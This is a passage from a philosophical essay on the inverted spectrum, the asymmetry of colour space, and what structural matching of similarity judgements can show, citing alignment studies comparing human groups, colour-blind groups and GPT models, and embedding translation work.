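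The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes the simplest version of the inverted spectrum as a half turn of the hue circle, which swaps red with green and blue with yellow. But colours also differ in lightness and saturation, and across all three dimensions they form an irregular solid. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so someone with this inversion would judge the most vivid colours she calls "blue" to be lighter than those she calls "yellow". People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green, so she would confuse some colours that others can tell apart.

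The vision scientist Stephen Palmer pointed out in 1999 that three other inversions avoid the problem with yellow. One exchanges red with green, another exchanges blue with yellow and also black with white, and the third does both. In an idealised colour space where these three worked perfectly, they and the mapping that changes nothing would form a group of four automorphisms. An anchor for white would rule out the two that exchange black with white, but red and green would still be interchangeable.

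Real colour space seems to lack even these symmetries. Dark yellow is brown, which looks quite different from yellow, while dark blue still looks blue. Pale bluish red is pink, but pale greenish yellow looks much like a stronger greenish yellow. The philosopher C. L. Hardin discusses how red seems warm and blue cool, perhaps for reasons other than learned associations with temperature.

Defenders of the inverted spectrum reply that other creatures could have a more symmetric colour space. Sydney Shoemaker suggested someone who sees only black, white and grey, and Ned Block suggested people who name light green as naturally as we name pink. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon object that any possible colour space must be asymmetric. If they are right, the inverted spectrum loses its best case, but the weekday puzzle is unaffected because the order of the days doesn't depend on what anything is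 like to experience.

### Comparing people's colours

An asymmetry helps to identify colours only if it is large enough to show up in people's judgements. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) collected similarity judgements of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people. They repeatedly formed two separate groups of 128 people, estimated the distances between colours for each group, and aligned the groups by optimal transport. This method also minimises a Gromov–Wasserstein distance, but it can match one colour to several, with a probability for each. They ran it from 200 starting points, kept the best fit, and used the colours' labels only to check the result.

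Between groups with typical vision, the method matched 51% of the colours correctly on average, compared with about 1% by chance. For 94% of the colours, the right one was among the five most likely matches. Most of the mistakes were therefore between similar colours, since regularly swapping reds with greens would often have put the right colour well outside the top five.

Suppose an inverted person takes this test, and she sees each colour i as others see a(i). The distance she reports between i and j is then D(a(i), a(j)). If a is an exact automorphism, this equals D(i, j), so her judgements are the same as everyone else's, and matching her red with their red fits perfectly. If a is only nearly an automorphism, her distances differ slightly, and the best match pairs her i with other people's a(i), which would be the sign of an inversion. The test can therefore detect an inversion only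 if the asymmetry of colour space is larger than the noise.

The experiment couldn't have identified an individual inverted person, because each participant judged at most 162 of the 4,371 pairs. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that a reliable match for one individual would take more than 4,000 judgements. A few inverted people in a group of 128 would hardly have affected the average.

Groups of colour-blind people also matched each other well, with 57% of colours correct. Only 3.8% of colours were matched correctly between colour-blind and typical groups, although the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.66 in one example. The colour-blind groups judged reds and greens to be similar, which probably disrupts the match even though much of the overall structure is the same.

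A correlation assumes that red in one system matches red in the other, so it can be high even when the distances are too imprecise to identify the colours. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) found this in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, when they compared people with typical vision to two older OpenAI models, which received each colour as a written code, and to two standard systems of colour coordinates.

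| Compared with people's judgements | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB coordinates | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB coordinates | 0.60 | 5.4% |

LAB had a higher correlation than GPT-3.5 but a worse match. GPT-4 matched people better than the groups of people matched each other, presumably in part because GPT-4 was compared with the average judgements of all 426 participants, which are less noisy.

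### What a match identifies

Kawakita and colleagues treat a structural match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. The GPT-4 result is one reason for their caution, since a language model can match the structure of people's similarity judgements without being conscious. Allen likewise argues, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, that a shared structure doesn't show that people see the same colours. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) criticise a similar study of children. They argue that early visual signals explain such judgements well, so the judgements can't isolate what an experience is like.

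Rigidity rules out exchanging colours within the space, but it doesn't answer these worries, because someone might instead have 93 entirely different experiences with the same distances among them. Ross's *Spectrum Inversion* describes the corresponding objection to Austen Clark, who hoped to explain what colours are like by explaining how similar they are. A full explanation of the similarities might still leave out the individual experiences. The objection is closer to Newman's problem than to the weekday puzzle, because the experiences are replaced rather than rearranged.

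The same limit applies to representation. Goldstone and Rogosky say that their program can find that Joan's concept of a mushroom corresponds to John's, but not that either concept is about mushrooms. They also cite Hilary Putnam's story of a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes looks like water but isn't H₂O. A person on Earth and her double there have concepts of water that would match perfectly, yet Putnam held that they mean different things.

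A match is informative when we already know how to interpret one of the systems. If we know German, matching "cat" with *Katze* tells us what "cat" means. Jha and colleagues used vec2vec this way on emails from the energy company Enron. They started with only one model's embeddings of the emails, translated these into a second model's space, and used an existing method to turn the results back into text. For some pairs of models, this revealed something about as many as 80% of the emails. The method worked because they could give the second model any text and see which embedding it produced. Lenat and Feigenbaum's proposal also includes an interpreted system, since they expected us to recover CYC's names from our own knowledge of the world.

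Those who think invariants are sufficient can cite these results, because in a rigid domain the invariants alone are enough to distinguish every item. A critic who thinks content is missing can point out that two copies of the bakery's network, both a day behind, would match perfectly, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

Even if inputs and outputs supply content, matching an uninterpreted system to an interpreted one is better seen as evidence about what its states stand for than as the source of their content. An outside observer can match two systems that have never affected each other. The clock in the cellar was different, because someone set it by the sun. A match is good evidence when both systems learned their structure from the same part of the world.

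Quine would regard a match between two systems as a translation. If the domain is rigid, its structure favours one translation over the others. But Quine could still apply the same proxy function to both systems, which would preserve the match while changing what everything in it refers to.

### A symmetric part of a rigid whole

Dropping relations from a structure can only add symmetries, so a vocabulary might be rigid as a whole even though the relations that one mechanism uses are symmetric. "Monday" and "Tuesday" relate differently to "weekend", "office" and "church", and a program could use these differences to find a language model's state for Monday. But if the component that adds three days responds only to the order of the days, all seven shifts remain symmetries of the relations it uses.

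The two scheduling networks show how both can be true. Network A represents Monday by s0 and network B by s1, but their middle layers are identical. A program that compared only the steps in the middle layers would find seven equally good matches, including one that pairs A's s0 with B's s0. If we also gave it the connections to the words, and enough relations among the words to tell the days apart, it would correctly pair A's s0 with B's s1. We would then know which state goes with "Monday" in each network, but the explanation of how the middle layers add three days would not change.

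A component that blocks appointments on Sundays, by contrast, uses a relation that no shift preserves. A match between embeddings draws on all the relations at once, so only interventions on the network can show which of them a component uses.
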